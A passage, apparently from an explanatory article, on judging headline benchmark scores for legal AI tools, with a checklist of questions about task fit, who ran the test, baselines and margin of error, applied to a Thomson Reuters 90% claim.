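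Courts and bars have so far concentrated on the lawyers who use these tools. By May 2024, more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Guha and colleagues write that few rules apply to the products themselves. A court that buys a tool for its own staff could require scores by type of case in the contract, without waiting for a new rule.

### Questions to ask about a headline number

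Most readers will see only a claim such as "88% on legal reasoning". These questions for judging such a claim start with the ones most likely to be decisive.

1. What did the model have to do, and is it close to the work I need done? If it isn't, the number doesn't matter.
2. Who wrote the test, who ran it, and do they sell the model?
3. Does the number cover the whole benchmark, and which version? Is it an average, a share of criteria met or a share of tasks passed in full?
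4. What would a very simple method score, and how often do experts agree on the answers?
5. Which model came second, when did it come out, and did it get the same help?
6. How many questions were there? With n questions, the margin of error on a score is at most about 100/√n points, so 10 points for 100 questions and 5 for 400. It is wider if many questions share a source.
7. What are the scores on the tasks closest to mine?

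Thomson Reuters' figure of 90% is strong on the first question, because the company tested what its customers ask. It is weak on the second, and the company's reply doesn't answer most of the others. A buyer could ask the company the remaining questions, or request a trial and grade the answers to fifty questions from recent work. Fifty questions are enough to distinguish a score of 90% from one of 42%, but not from one of 85%.
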